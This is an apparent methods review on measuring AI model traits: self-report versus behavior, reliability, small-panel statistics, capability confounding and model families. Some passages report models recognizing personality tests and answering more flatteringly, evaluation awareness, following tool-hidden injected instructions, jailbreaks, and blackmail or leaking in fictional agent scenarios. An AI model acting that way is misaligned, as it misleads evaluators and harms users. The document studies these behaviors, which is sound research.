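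Chance alone can produce a sizable coefficient. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) analyzed 19 traits in 73–89 altered versions of each of three base models. The three factors matched across the base models with coefficients of .92 or higher, but 5% of comparisons with random data exceeded .58. That threshold doesn't apply to the Contreras study, which had a different number of items and subjects, but it shows why a coefficient of .6 is unimpressive.

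Contreras derived his factors from runs 1–15 and repeated the analysis on runs 16–30. Congruence between the two sets of factors ranged from .957 to .976. He then averaged each model's first 15 runs and analyzed the resulting table of 25 models by 240 statements. The factors matched the originals at .990 or higher, and 218 of the 240 statements stayed with the same factor.

The second check is useful because it shows that the factors come mainly from differences between models, not from noise between runs. Contreras presents both checks as evidence on whether other models would produce the same factors, but neither can show this because both use the same 25 models, whose answers hardly change from run to run.

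Contreras ran a harder test by leaving out each of the 17 developers in turn and repeating the analysis on the remaining models. Every factor kept a congruence of at least .95 in 11 of the 17 analyses, and each of those 11 had dropped only one model. The weakest factor's congruence fell to .839 without Google's three models and to .806 without Anthropic's three. Removing just one model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, lowered one factor's congruence to .867.

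The largest change came from removing OpenAI's four models, which lowered verbosity to .611. One of the four, GPT-5.4 Nano, had a self-described verbosity score 3.72 standard deviations below the panel's average, while the next lowest was 1.50 below. The squared distances from the average sum to 24 across all the models, and GPT-5.4 Nano contributes 13.8 of that, or about 58% of the panel's variance in self-described verbosity. A factor that depends so heavily on one model may not reappear in another panel.

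The five factors also fit poorly in confirmatory factor analysis, which specifies which statements belong to which factor and measures how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in other data, here runs 16–30. On the comparative fit index, 0 means the arrangement fits no better than assuming that the statements are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect fit. Contreras had set a standard of more than .90 in advance. The five factors scored .528, or .646 when he let every statement load on every factor. A second index, which measures error relative to the factor model's complexity, narrowly met its standard. When he kept only the four best statements for each factor, the comparative fit index rose to .864, or .943 when every statement could load on every factor.

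Poor fit and high congruence are compatible, because the same five patterns can appear in both halves of the runs while leaving many of the correlations between statements unexplained. Contreras accepts the poor fit and bases his case for the factors on congruence. The leave-one-developer-out results are therefore especially important, since they are the only congruence figures for which the set of models changes.

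### Comparing the scores with behavior

Even an imperfect scale might predict what models do. To test this, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. In one request, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner and asks for thoughts. Another asks about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator.

A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, giving 906 ratings. For each reply they judged five statements, one per trait, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for guardedness. Three language models also rated the replies on the same statements, and none rated replies from its own developer's models. Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and correlated the averages with the self-report scores.

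The ceiling in the last column is the highest correlation that the noise in the scores allows.

| Trait | Self-report with humans | Humans with model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 | .78 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 | .56 |
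| Average | .09 | .51 | | |

Human raters and model judges agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of .51. Self-report agreed with neither, averaging .09 with the humans and .13 with the judges. The agreement between humans and judges shows that the replies contain differences between models that an observer can detect. Without that agreement, the failure of self-report to match either would tell us little.

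Two kinds of self-report also disagreed. For each candidate tendency, Contreras correlated the models' ratings of the statements with their choices in the scenarios, and the correlations averaged −.067. These methods are fairly similar in Campbell and Fiske's terms, yet they ranked the models in unrelated orders. The gap between self-report and behavior may therefore be partly due to the rating format, since the statements resemble a survey and the behavioral requests resemble ordinary chats. Contreras didn't test reworded statements, so he can't tell whether the format explains the gap.

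Self-report correlated with the model judges on one trait, responsiveness, at .53, compared with .18 for the humans. The judges and self-reports may reflect an idea of helpfulness that people don't share. If a single trait explained all three measures, the correlation between self-report and humans should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about .32. The observed .18 is lower, but the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from −.36 to .07, which includes zero, so 25 models can't rule out a single trait. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the link between self-report and judges, since controlling for them raised the correlation to .67.

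These results correct an earlier version of the study, in which Contreras averaged the statements without reversing those that loaded negatively. For guardedness, the faulty score correlated −.42 with the correct one. Boldness had correlated −.39 with human ratings and now correlates .10. The published alphas did not reveal the problem because he had calculated them on correctly aligned items. His main conclusion did not change, but the responsiveness result went from a formal rejection of a single trait to a suggestive pattern.

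### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in the ratings could be hiding a real relationship. Contreras estimated their reliability by splitting each model's human ratings randomly in half, correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models, and applying the Spearman–Brown formula. Repeating this 1,000 times gave the values in the table, from .31 to .62.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities' product undoes the weakening described earlier:

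r_corrected = r_observed / √(Rₓ · R_y)

The denominator is also the ceiling on the observed correlation, because a true correlation of 1 would be observed as that value. For verbosity, the reliability is .994 for self-reports and .31 for human ratings, so the ceiling is √(.994 × .31), or .56. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by .56 gives a corrected correlation of .71. On this estimate, self-reports track verbosity quite well, and the observed correlation is low mostly because the human ratings are noisy.

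The other four correlations are still small after the correction, at .26 for responsiveness, .14 for boldness, and −.18 for both deference and guardedness. Noisy ratings are a particularly poor explanation of guardedness's weak correlation, because guardedness has the most reliable human ratings of the five traits.

A corrected correlation is no more certain than the observed one, because it keeps the observed correlation's sampling error and adds error from the reliability estimates, which come from the same 25 models. The formula also assumes that the noise in the two measures is independent, and the correction can't remove the effects of stable answering habits.

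### How uncertain a correlation is at twenty-five models

If a researcher drew many panels of 25 models from one large population, the correlation would vary from panel to panel. The usual way to estimate how much is the Fisher transformation, which converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

A correlation of .40 has a Fisher z of 0.424. With 25 models, the standard error is 1/√22, or 0.213, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.213 = 0.418 on either side, from 0.006 to 0.842. This converts back to correlations of about .01 to .69. Models' reports of their own verbosity could therefore be anything from almost useless to a good guide to how people see them. Dividing both ends by the ceiling of .56 gives a corrected interval from .01 to more than 1.2, which includes impossible correlations above 1.

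Contreras instead used the bootstrap, drawing 25 models at random from the panel with repeats allowed, recalculating the correlation, and repeating this 10,000 times. His interval for verbosity includes zero. The two intervals probably differ in part because of GPT-5.4 Nano, which humans also rated the least verbose model in the panel. About 36% of random draws leave out any given model, and draws without Nano lose an extreme point that supports the correlation. The Fisher interval assumes roughly normal scores and makes no special allowance for such a point. In a separate check, leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from .20 to .47.

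Sampling error also limits a study's power, which is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when a relationship of a given size exists. The table applies the Fisher formula to a correlation of .40 for four panel sizes, including the nine models in the Shao study and the 50 in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues.

| Models | 95% interval around r = .40 | Power to detect a true r of .40 |
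|---|---|---|
| 9 | −.36 to .84 | 18% |
| 25 | .01 to .69 | 51% |
| 50 | .14 to .61 | 83% |
| 100 | .22 to .55 | 99% |

With 25 models, a study has about an even chance of detecting a correlation of .40. An 80% chance would require a true correlation of about .54. Contreras estimates that confirming the verbosity result at 80% power would take about 50 models, and the formula gives 47. Both figures assume independent models. Related models contribute less information, so a panel drawn from 17 developers has an effective sample size smaller than its number of models.

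### Which null results are informative

A correlation near zero is informative if its interval excludes the values that would matter. The low average across the five traits meets this condition, because its bootstrap interval runs from −.07 to .18, well below the .51 that humans and model judges reached. Dividing the top of the interval by the average ceiling of about .65 still gives only .28. If self-reports on these scales were generally a good guide to how people see the models' replies, the average should have been higher.

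Guardedness is the most informative individual trait. Its Fisher interval runs from −.51 to .27, and the upper end rises to about .35 after correction, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely, at least across all 20 requests. But few of those requests call for caution. A question about litter boxes, for example, gives a guarded model little chance to show the trait. On the four requests written to test guardedness, the correlation was .35, with a bootstrap interval from −.05 to .62. That is too uncertain to count as a success, but it is a reason to limit the null result to the full set of requests.

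The data rule out much less for boldness and responsiveness, whose intervals reach .48 and .54 before correction and about .7 and .8 after. Deference is the least informative of the four traits. The human ratings were unreliable, humans and judges barely agreed, and every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point self-report scale. The models differed only in how strongly they disagreed with deferential descriptions of themselves, so there was little variation in self-report to compare with behavior.

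Counting words gives a check on verbosity that doesn't depend on raters. Self-described verbosity correlated only .12 with the average length of a model's replies, with a bootstrap interval from −.23 to .47. This is evidence against a close relationship with length, and unreliable human ratings can't explain the low correlation. But the scale mostly describes preambles, caveats and offers of help, so a model could have many of those habits and still write short replies. Self-described verbosity correlated .35 with a count of offers to continue, with an interval from .01 to .64. Human ratings of verbosity tracked length moderately (.44), and the judges' ratings tracked it closely (.87).

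The count of refusal phrases is not a useful test of guardedness. People tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (r = −.42), probably because the phrases included polite suggestions to see a doctor or lawyer. Contreras discards the measure, even though its correlation with self-reported guardedness was fairly encouraging (r = .39).

He also correlated each of the five scales with each of the Big Five traits. The largest of the 25 correlations was .53, and none remained significant after he corrected for testing so many at once. Comparisons by country of origin, architecture and size were equally inconclusive. With so few models in each group, a real difference could easily go undetected.

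## Capability as a hidden cause of trait correlations

Suppose that, across a panel of models, those that describe themselves as conscientious also finish more of the tasks in a behavioral test. A shared trait would explain this correlation, but so would capability. More capable models may be better both at choosing answers that sound conscientious and at finishing tasks, even if neither skill has anything to do with conscientiousness. Capability would then be a confounder, a third variable that affects both measures.

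Ability is a likely confounder in any panel that mixes models of different sizes and ages. Models with more parameters or more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that went into training) generally do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Newer models do too, because developers improve their data and methods as well as spending more compute. Mixing sizes and ages is an easy way to get variance between models, but much of that variance may be in ability.

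### How ability affects trait scores

A model has to understand an item before its answer can reflect a trait. A weak model may overlook the "not" in a reversed item or mix up which end of the scale means agreement, so its scores on balanced scales tend toward the middle. Suppose the weak models in a panel score about 3 on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, while the capable ones score about 4.5 on both. The two traits' scores will then correlate strongly across the panel, even if they are unrelated among models of equal capability.

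More capable models may also be better at recognizing a personality test, and may therefore give more flattering answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 on a five-point scale with one item per prompt to 2.02 with 20, and its scores on the four desirable traits all rose. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling GPT-4 that a single item came from a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five items together, so the shift seems to come from recognizing the test.

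Scores generally shifted more in larger or newer models when a prompt contained more items. Going from 1 to 10 items per prompt moved scores by 0.48 human standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and 1.06 for GPT-4, and by 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.62 for the larger Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 also identified the personality survey from five items more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Flattering answers raise four of the trait scores and lower the fifth, so if models differ in how much they flatter themselves, all five traits would correlate across a panel.

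But eight models are too few to show that size is the cause. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in the study both had 70 billion parameters, yet Llama 2 shifted by 0.18 and Llama 3 by 0.98. Newer training data or a different post-training method probably matters as well.

A newer experiment, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026), found no uniform relation between model size and socially desirable responding. It tested three sizes of model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models' scores shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. The experiment also had the models choose which of two statements described the person better, where the statements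 were about equally desirable but belonged to different traits. In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts (nine models, five traits) remained statistically significant.

This experiment measures how far models can fake their answers when told to, which may differ from how favorably they describe themselves unprompted, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The paired format limits one way in which ability can affect trait scores, but its scores usually matched the assigned profiles somewhat less closely than ordinary ratings did.

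Ability affects behavioral scores more directly, and can raise or lower them. Models score higher on a test of helpfulness when they solve the user's problem. On a test of caution that counts completed harmful tasks, a model scores well if it refuses, but also if it tries and fails.

### One dimension dominates ability scores

To adjust for ability, researchers usually use a capability composite, a single score for general ability calculated from several benchmarks (standard tests with known answers). A single score is a reasonable summary because models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlations, which are calculated from the models' ranks instead of their scores. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was .73. It was .79 for benchmarks in the same category, such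 as mathematics or coding, and .68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The choice of models accounts for some of this agreement. One of the benchmarks has scores for models released between 2019 and 2025, and models that far apart in age will fall in much the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering only recent models may correlate less with each other.

Principal component analysis summarizes such a table of scores as weighted sums of the benchmark scores, called components. The first component has the largest possible variance across models, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance and had a positive weight for every benchmark. The second was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise.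 Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The first component may reflect one underlying ability that helps with everything, or it may reflect developers working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the latter explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. If that explanation is right, a capability composite partly measures developers' overall effort, and it could correlate with a trait simply because developers worked on that trait too.

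Epoch AI's own composite comes from a formula in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ[α_b(C_m − D_b)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

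*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in a public leaderboard. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half the variation in the models' positions on that factor. Subtracting the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted reduced the first factor's share to 59.6%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain (95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points).

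### Comparing safety scores with ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used a capability composite to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond ability. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on several ability benchmarks, and standardize each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Call the score of model i on benchmark j Bᵢⱼ.
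2. Find the first principal component, which gives a weight wⱼ for each benchmark.
3. Calculate each model's capability score as the weighted sum cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ.
4. Orient each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculate its rank correlation with the capability scores across the models.

Ren and colleagues applied this method to 12 ability benchmarks, with separate panels of 27 base models and 26 chat models. The first component captured 78.3% of the variance in the base models and 70.8% in the chat models. The chat models varied widely in ability. For example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, while Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

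Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences closely tracked capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, correlated .787 with the capability score. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, correlated .621. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated .675 with one another on average. Among chat models with available compute estimates, the two measures' correlations with training compute alone were nearly the same, at .798 and .615.

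Ren and colleagues conclude that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with ability, so a developer could present a more capable model as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. The correlation is easy to explain for the two preference measures, since people prefer competent answers. A trait like caution has no obvious tie to ability, and its correlation could even be negative.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still partly measure something else. MT-Bench ranks correlate at .787 with ranks on the capability score, which leaves about 38% of the variance in the MT-Bench ranks unexplained (1 − .787² ≈ .38). A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

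### Adjusting a correlation for ability

The Safetywashing method looks at one safety score at a time. To find out whether ability explains the correlation between two trait measures, x and y, a researcher needs three correlations: r_xy between the measures, and r_xc and r_yc between each measure and the capability composite c. If ability is the only connection between x and y, r_xy should equal r_xc times r_yc. The partial correlation is based on how far r_xy departs from that product:

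r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc · r_yc) / √[(1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)]

The same number results from fitting one straight line that predicts x from c and another that predicts y from c, then correlating the two sets of prediction errors.

Suppose self-rated and behavioral conscientiousness correlate .50 across a panel, and correlate .70 and .60 with the ability composite. Ability alone would produce a correlation of .70 × .60 = .42. Subtracting this from .50 leaves .08, and dividing by √(.51 × .64) = .57 gives a partial correlation of .14, so most of the apparent agreement between the two methods disappears. But with only 25 models, the 95% interval around .14 runs from about −.28 to .51, so the data are compatible with no remaining relationship and with one as strong as the original.

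### Four safety benchmarks and up to 22 models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made this kind of adjustment with safety tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four benchmarks:

- R-Judge presents 571 records of agents' actions and asks the model whether each record is safe.
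- InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the output of a tool and checks whether the model follows them.
- AgentHarm requests harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task the model completes.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but Wang and colleagues had results for only five models, too few for a useful correlation.

The capability composite is the average of standardized scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. All the correlations are rank correlations.

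The link between R-Judge scores and ability depends heavily on the scoring rule. The official score, F1, combines recall, the share of unsafe records the model catches, with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Specificity is the share of harmless records the model calls harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
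|---|---|---|
| F1 | .76 | .62 |
| Balanced accuracy | .71 | .49 |
| Specificity | .16 | .07 |

All six correlations come from the same verdicts by the same 20 models. A researcher who used F1 would conclude that R-Judge largely tests ability, while one who used specificity would see little connection. Another weakness of F1 is that always answering "unsafe" would earn .690, more than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

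Wang and colleagues then compared the safety scores with three outside measures: success at 40 ordinary customer-service tasks, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios, and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The top row of the table shows the composite's correlation with each measure, and the other rows show partial correlations adjusted for the composite.

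| | Ordinary tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite, unadjusted | .60 | −.44 | .08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −.09 | .37 | −.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | .19 | .04 | −.20 |
| InjecAgent | .16 | .28 | .21 |
| AgentHarm | −.23 | .13 | .72 |

More capable models tended to succeed more often at ordinary tasks, but also to blackmail and leak more often. The only partial correlation clearly different from zero was .72, between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation mainly shows that two tests of the same tendency agree. Capability was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance in this panel, so it could not have explained much of that agreement.

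Even this result depends on assumptions about two models that had no usable AgentHarm score. When Wang and colleagues resampled the developers, the 95% interval ran from .17 to .97, but assuming that both models were very safe widens it to between −.22 and .90, which includes zero. The other partial correlations are less informative. With about 20 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is roughly .6 or larger, so moderate relationships could easily have been missed.

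Correlations from small panels can be misleading. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated −.64 in the first seven models but .02 in the full set of 18. The early result looked like a trade-off, since a model that treats everything as dangerous would refuse harmful tasks but also flag harmless records as unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B fits this explanation, with the highest AgentHarm safety of all (.89) and a specificity of only .04, but o3-mini scored well on both. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least .5 in size, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would reach that size about as often.

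The correlations with ability were also unstable. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was .85 in the first nine models but .16 in 20. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the panel to about 40 models, the composite's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −.44 to −.16, and it was .07 in the 19 added models alone. The change could be due to chance, but a correlation with ability from one panel is still not a safe basis for adjusting scores in another.

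### When adjustment misleads

Partial correlation gives the right answer when ability is a common cause of both measures, but the three correlations can't show whether it is. For example, a habit of checking one's work might improve a model's ability, which in turn leads to more finished jobs. If the habit correlates .70 with the ability composite and the composite correlates .60 with finished jobs, the habit and finished jobs will correlate .42. The partial correlation will be zero even though the habit leads to more finished jobs, because adjusting for ability removes the path through which the habit has its effect. The three correlations would be the same if ability were instead a common cause with equally strong links to both measures.

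Adjusting for a benchmark composite can even create a correlation. Suppose patience and curiosity are unrelated across models, but each correlates .50 with the composite because each helps on benchmarks. The partial correlation between them is then (0 − .25)/.75, or −.33. Among models with equal benchmark scores, the less patient ones tend to be more curious, because their curiosity makes up for the points they lose through impatience.

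Measuring a trait can also require a certain level of ability. On InjecAgent, the share of a model's outputs that the scorer could use ranged from 38.7% to 100% and correlated .55 with the capability composite. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest share, with 116 usable outputs out of 300, and resisted the hidden instructions in 31.9% of those 116. Its score across all 300 would be 12.3% if every unusable output counted as a failure and 73.7% if every one counted as resistance. Partial correlation cannot recover what the model would have done if it had used the tools properly. A better approach is to set a minimum standard for valid answers before the analysis, as Wang and colleagues did when they dropped a model from R-Judge because 21% of its output was unreadable. The conclusions then apply only to models that meet the standard.

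Even when ability is a common cause, the composite measures it imperfectly. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, while AgentHarm requires planning and tool use. Adjusting for the wrong kind of ability leaves some of the confounding, and so does random error in the composite. In the earlier example, the correlations with the composite were .70 and .60, and the partial correlation was .14. If the composite's reliability is .84, its correlations with the two measures would be .76 and .65 without that error. Their product is .50, which equals the correlation between the two measures. Ability would then explain the whole correlation, and the partial correlation of .14 would come entirely from error in the composite.

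The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. A composite based mainly on coding would rank Claude models higher than one based on mathematics and images. If Claude models also stand out on a trait, the two composites could give different partial correlations. Researchers can check this by repeating the adjustment with several composites, and with release date or training compute instead.

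### Size ladders and matched panels

Researchers can choose models that make the role of ability easier to see, instead of adjusting for ability statistically. One option is a size ladder, a series of models from the same family that differ mainly in their number of parameters. If a trait score rises steadily with size in several families, ability probably contributes to it.

Studies using ladders have already complicated the findings on test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that larger models are better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use. It excluded Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included six sizes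 of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. It measured how well the activity inside each network separated test prompts from ordinary ones, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Separation of tests from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | .711, .791, .792, .690, .754, .730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | .756, .660, .586 |

Neither family improves steadily, and Gemma 2 gets worse. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly whether each text came from a test, their accuracy also fell, from 77.0% to 61.0% to 50.7%, where guessing would give 50%. A trend across families can therefore differ from the trends within them, so the larger models in a panel are not necessarily the ones that recognize a personality test.

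Patterns within developers were similarly mixed in Wang and colleagues' larger panel. The correlation between ability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was .71 for Anthropic's five models, .59 for OpenAI's eight, −.60 for Google's four and −1.00 for Mistral's four. Correlations from so few models are very imprecise, and these groups mix model generations as well as sizes. Still, the results don't support subtracting one common ability effect from every model's score.

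A ladder varies ability while holding much of the training recipe constant, so it is good for measuring ability's effect on a score. It doesn't remove that effect from a correlation between two traits, because both scores may change with size along the ladder. A panel of models with similar ability is more useful for removing it. Wang and colleagues compared several models with nearly equal composite ability scores. o3-mini scored .99 on avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok-4.3 scored .70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored .19. Differences that large must come from something other than ability, or from abilities the composite doesn't measure.

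Zhu suggests a simple form of matching, which is to compare models released at about the same time. This also controls for changes in training methods that no benchmark captures. But matching leaves fewer models, and if the composite is inaccurate, the matched models may still differ in ability. Selecting only the highest-scoring models can also create the same artificial trade-off as in the patience and curiosity example, because selecting on ability has much the same effect as adjusting for it.

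### Tendencies with an ideal range

Another approach is to design the measure so that ability matters less. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) distinguishes capabilities, where more is never worse, from propensities, where both too little and too much can cause failure. One of its examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will choose the 1% chance of $500, so both get the item wrong.

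A simple success rate treats these two models as equally bad, which looks like a lack of ability. To separate them, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u on the tendency θ, and multiply two S-shaped curves of the kind used for Epoch AI's composite:

P(success) = A · σ[a(θ − b_l)] · σ[a(b_u − θ)]

The first curve lowers the chance of success when there is too little of the tendency, and the second lowers it when there is too much. The slope a controls how sharply the chance of success falls at the limits, and A rescales the result so that the peak is 1. With limits of −2 and 2 and a slope of 1.65, the chance of success is 1 at θ = 0, about .54 at either limit, and .17 at −3 or 3. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary capability curve.

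Models at either extreme of a tendency can fail the same item, so a single failure doesn't show which extreme a model is at. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore combine many items with different limits and find the θ that best fits the whole pattern of successes and failures. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Because the questions are easy, a wrong answer is more likely to come from the tendency than from a lack of ability. They tested 12 models with prompts that pushed each tendency to different degrees, and the estimates usually moved in the intended direction. Without these prompts, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on avoiding risk, which is strongly risk-seeking, while a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10.

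The method estimates θ for each model separately, so researchers could use the estimates as trait scores in a panel. But GPT-4.1 set each item's limits from written guidelines, and any mistakes in these limits would affect every model's score. The practical gain has also been modest so far. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted which questions a model would get right on six existing benchmarks, first from the abilities each question required and then from abilities and tendencies together. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding tendencies improved predictions by .019 for benchmarks left out of the fitting, and by only .0015 for new questions from benchmarks included in it.

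### A factor that survived adjustment

Creativity is a useful test case because it is easy to mistake for general ability. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks in six areas, including brainstorming, storytelling, humor and science. Models that were creative in one area were usually creative in the others, and a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in the six area scores.

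General ability could produce that pattern, and the overall creativity score did correlate with several indicators of it.

| Indicator | Models | Correlation with creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with unfamiliar alphabets (reasoning) | 82 | .55 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 57 | .62 |
| Total number of parameters | 42 | .69 |

The correlation with size fell to .37 when Beaty and colleagues counted only the parameters active for each word. Many recent models use only part of the network at a time, so a researcher who adjusts for size has to decide whether to count all parameters or only the active ones.

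Beaty and colleagues removed the part of each area score that the reasoning puzzles predicted and repeated the analysis. The six areas still formed one consistent scale, though alpha fell from .96 to .91. This implies that the average correlation between areas fell from about .80 to .63, so reasoning explains some of the agreement but leaves a good deal unexplained.

But the adjustment used only one kind of puzzle. Puzzle scores correlate at .55 with the creativity score, which means they share about 30% of their variance, so much of the factor was almost certain to remain. The result rules out that creativity is just skill at these puzzles, but it could still be largely general ability. A stricter test would adjust for reasoning, knowledge and release date together, and allow for error in each.

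In a separate test, Beaty and colleagues had models rate 1,862 creative responses and measured how well each model's ratings agreed with people's. Across 74 models, a model's own creativity score correlated .66 with this agreement, and .34 after controlling for both the reasoning and knowledge tests.

They also compared each model with itself under different instructions or reasoning settings. On a smaller set of creative tasks, asking 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the change. Turning on extended reasoning in 10 models raised scores by only 0.34, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different models. Each model's size, training compute and release date stayed the same, so these can't explain why its score changed.

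## Why models from one family are not separate subjects

Adjusting for capability still treats each model in a panel as a separate subject, but panels usually contain many related models. Of the 25 models Contreras tested, 12 shared a developer with at least one other.

Models from one family can be alike for several reasons. Two assistants built on the same base model start post-training with identical parameters. Even when a developer trains a small and a large model separately, both usually learn from much the same text. In post-training, models from one family often learn from the same written examples and from raters who follow the same guidelines, so they pick up similar ways of refusing, apologizing or offering more help.

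A trait score can be split into a part that the family shares and a part that belongs to the model. For model i in family j,

xᵢⱼ = μ + fⱼ + mᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, fⱼ is how far family j lies from it, and mᵢⱼ is how far the model lies from its family. If the family parts have variance σ²_F and the model parts σ²_M, two siblings' scores have an expected correlation of σ²_F / (σ²_F + σ²_M). This is the intraclass correlation with families as the groups, and it measures how similar siblings are on the trait. With variances of 0.7 and 0.3, the similarity is .7.

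### How families create or hide a correlation

The invented panel below has two families of three models. The last two columns show two possible sets of refusals.

| Model | Self-rated caution | Refusals out of 20, case 1 | Refusals out of 20, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| A2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| A3 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| B1 | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| B2 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| B3 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Correlation within each family | | 0 | 1 |
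| Correlation over all six | | .70 | 0 |

In case 1, self-rated caution doesn't predict refusals within either family. The correlation of .70 comes entirely from family B scoring higher on both measures, which is one difference between two developers. In case 2, self-ratings predict refusals perfectly within each family, but models in family B rate themselves as more cautious and refuse less, so the two patterns cancel out when the families are combined.

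Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, compared the number of speakers with the number of distinct speech sounds across 1,182 languages. The correlation was .39 (interval .34 to .44), but when he estimated it separately between and within language families, it was .58 between them and −.07 within them. He concludes that the number of speakers doesn't directly affect the number of sounds, and that a third factor, probably connected to geography, explains the pattern between families.

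### Shared errors and fingerprints

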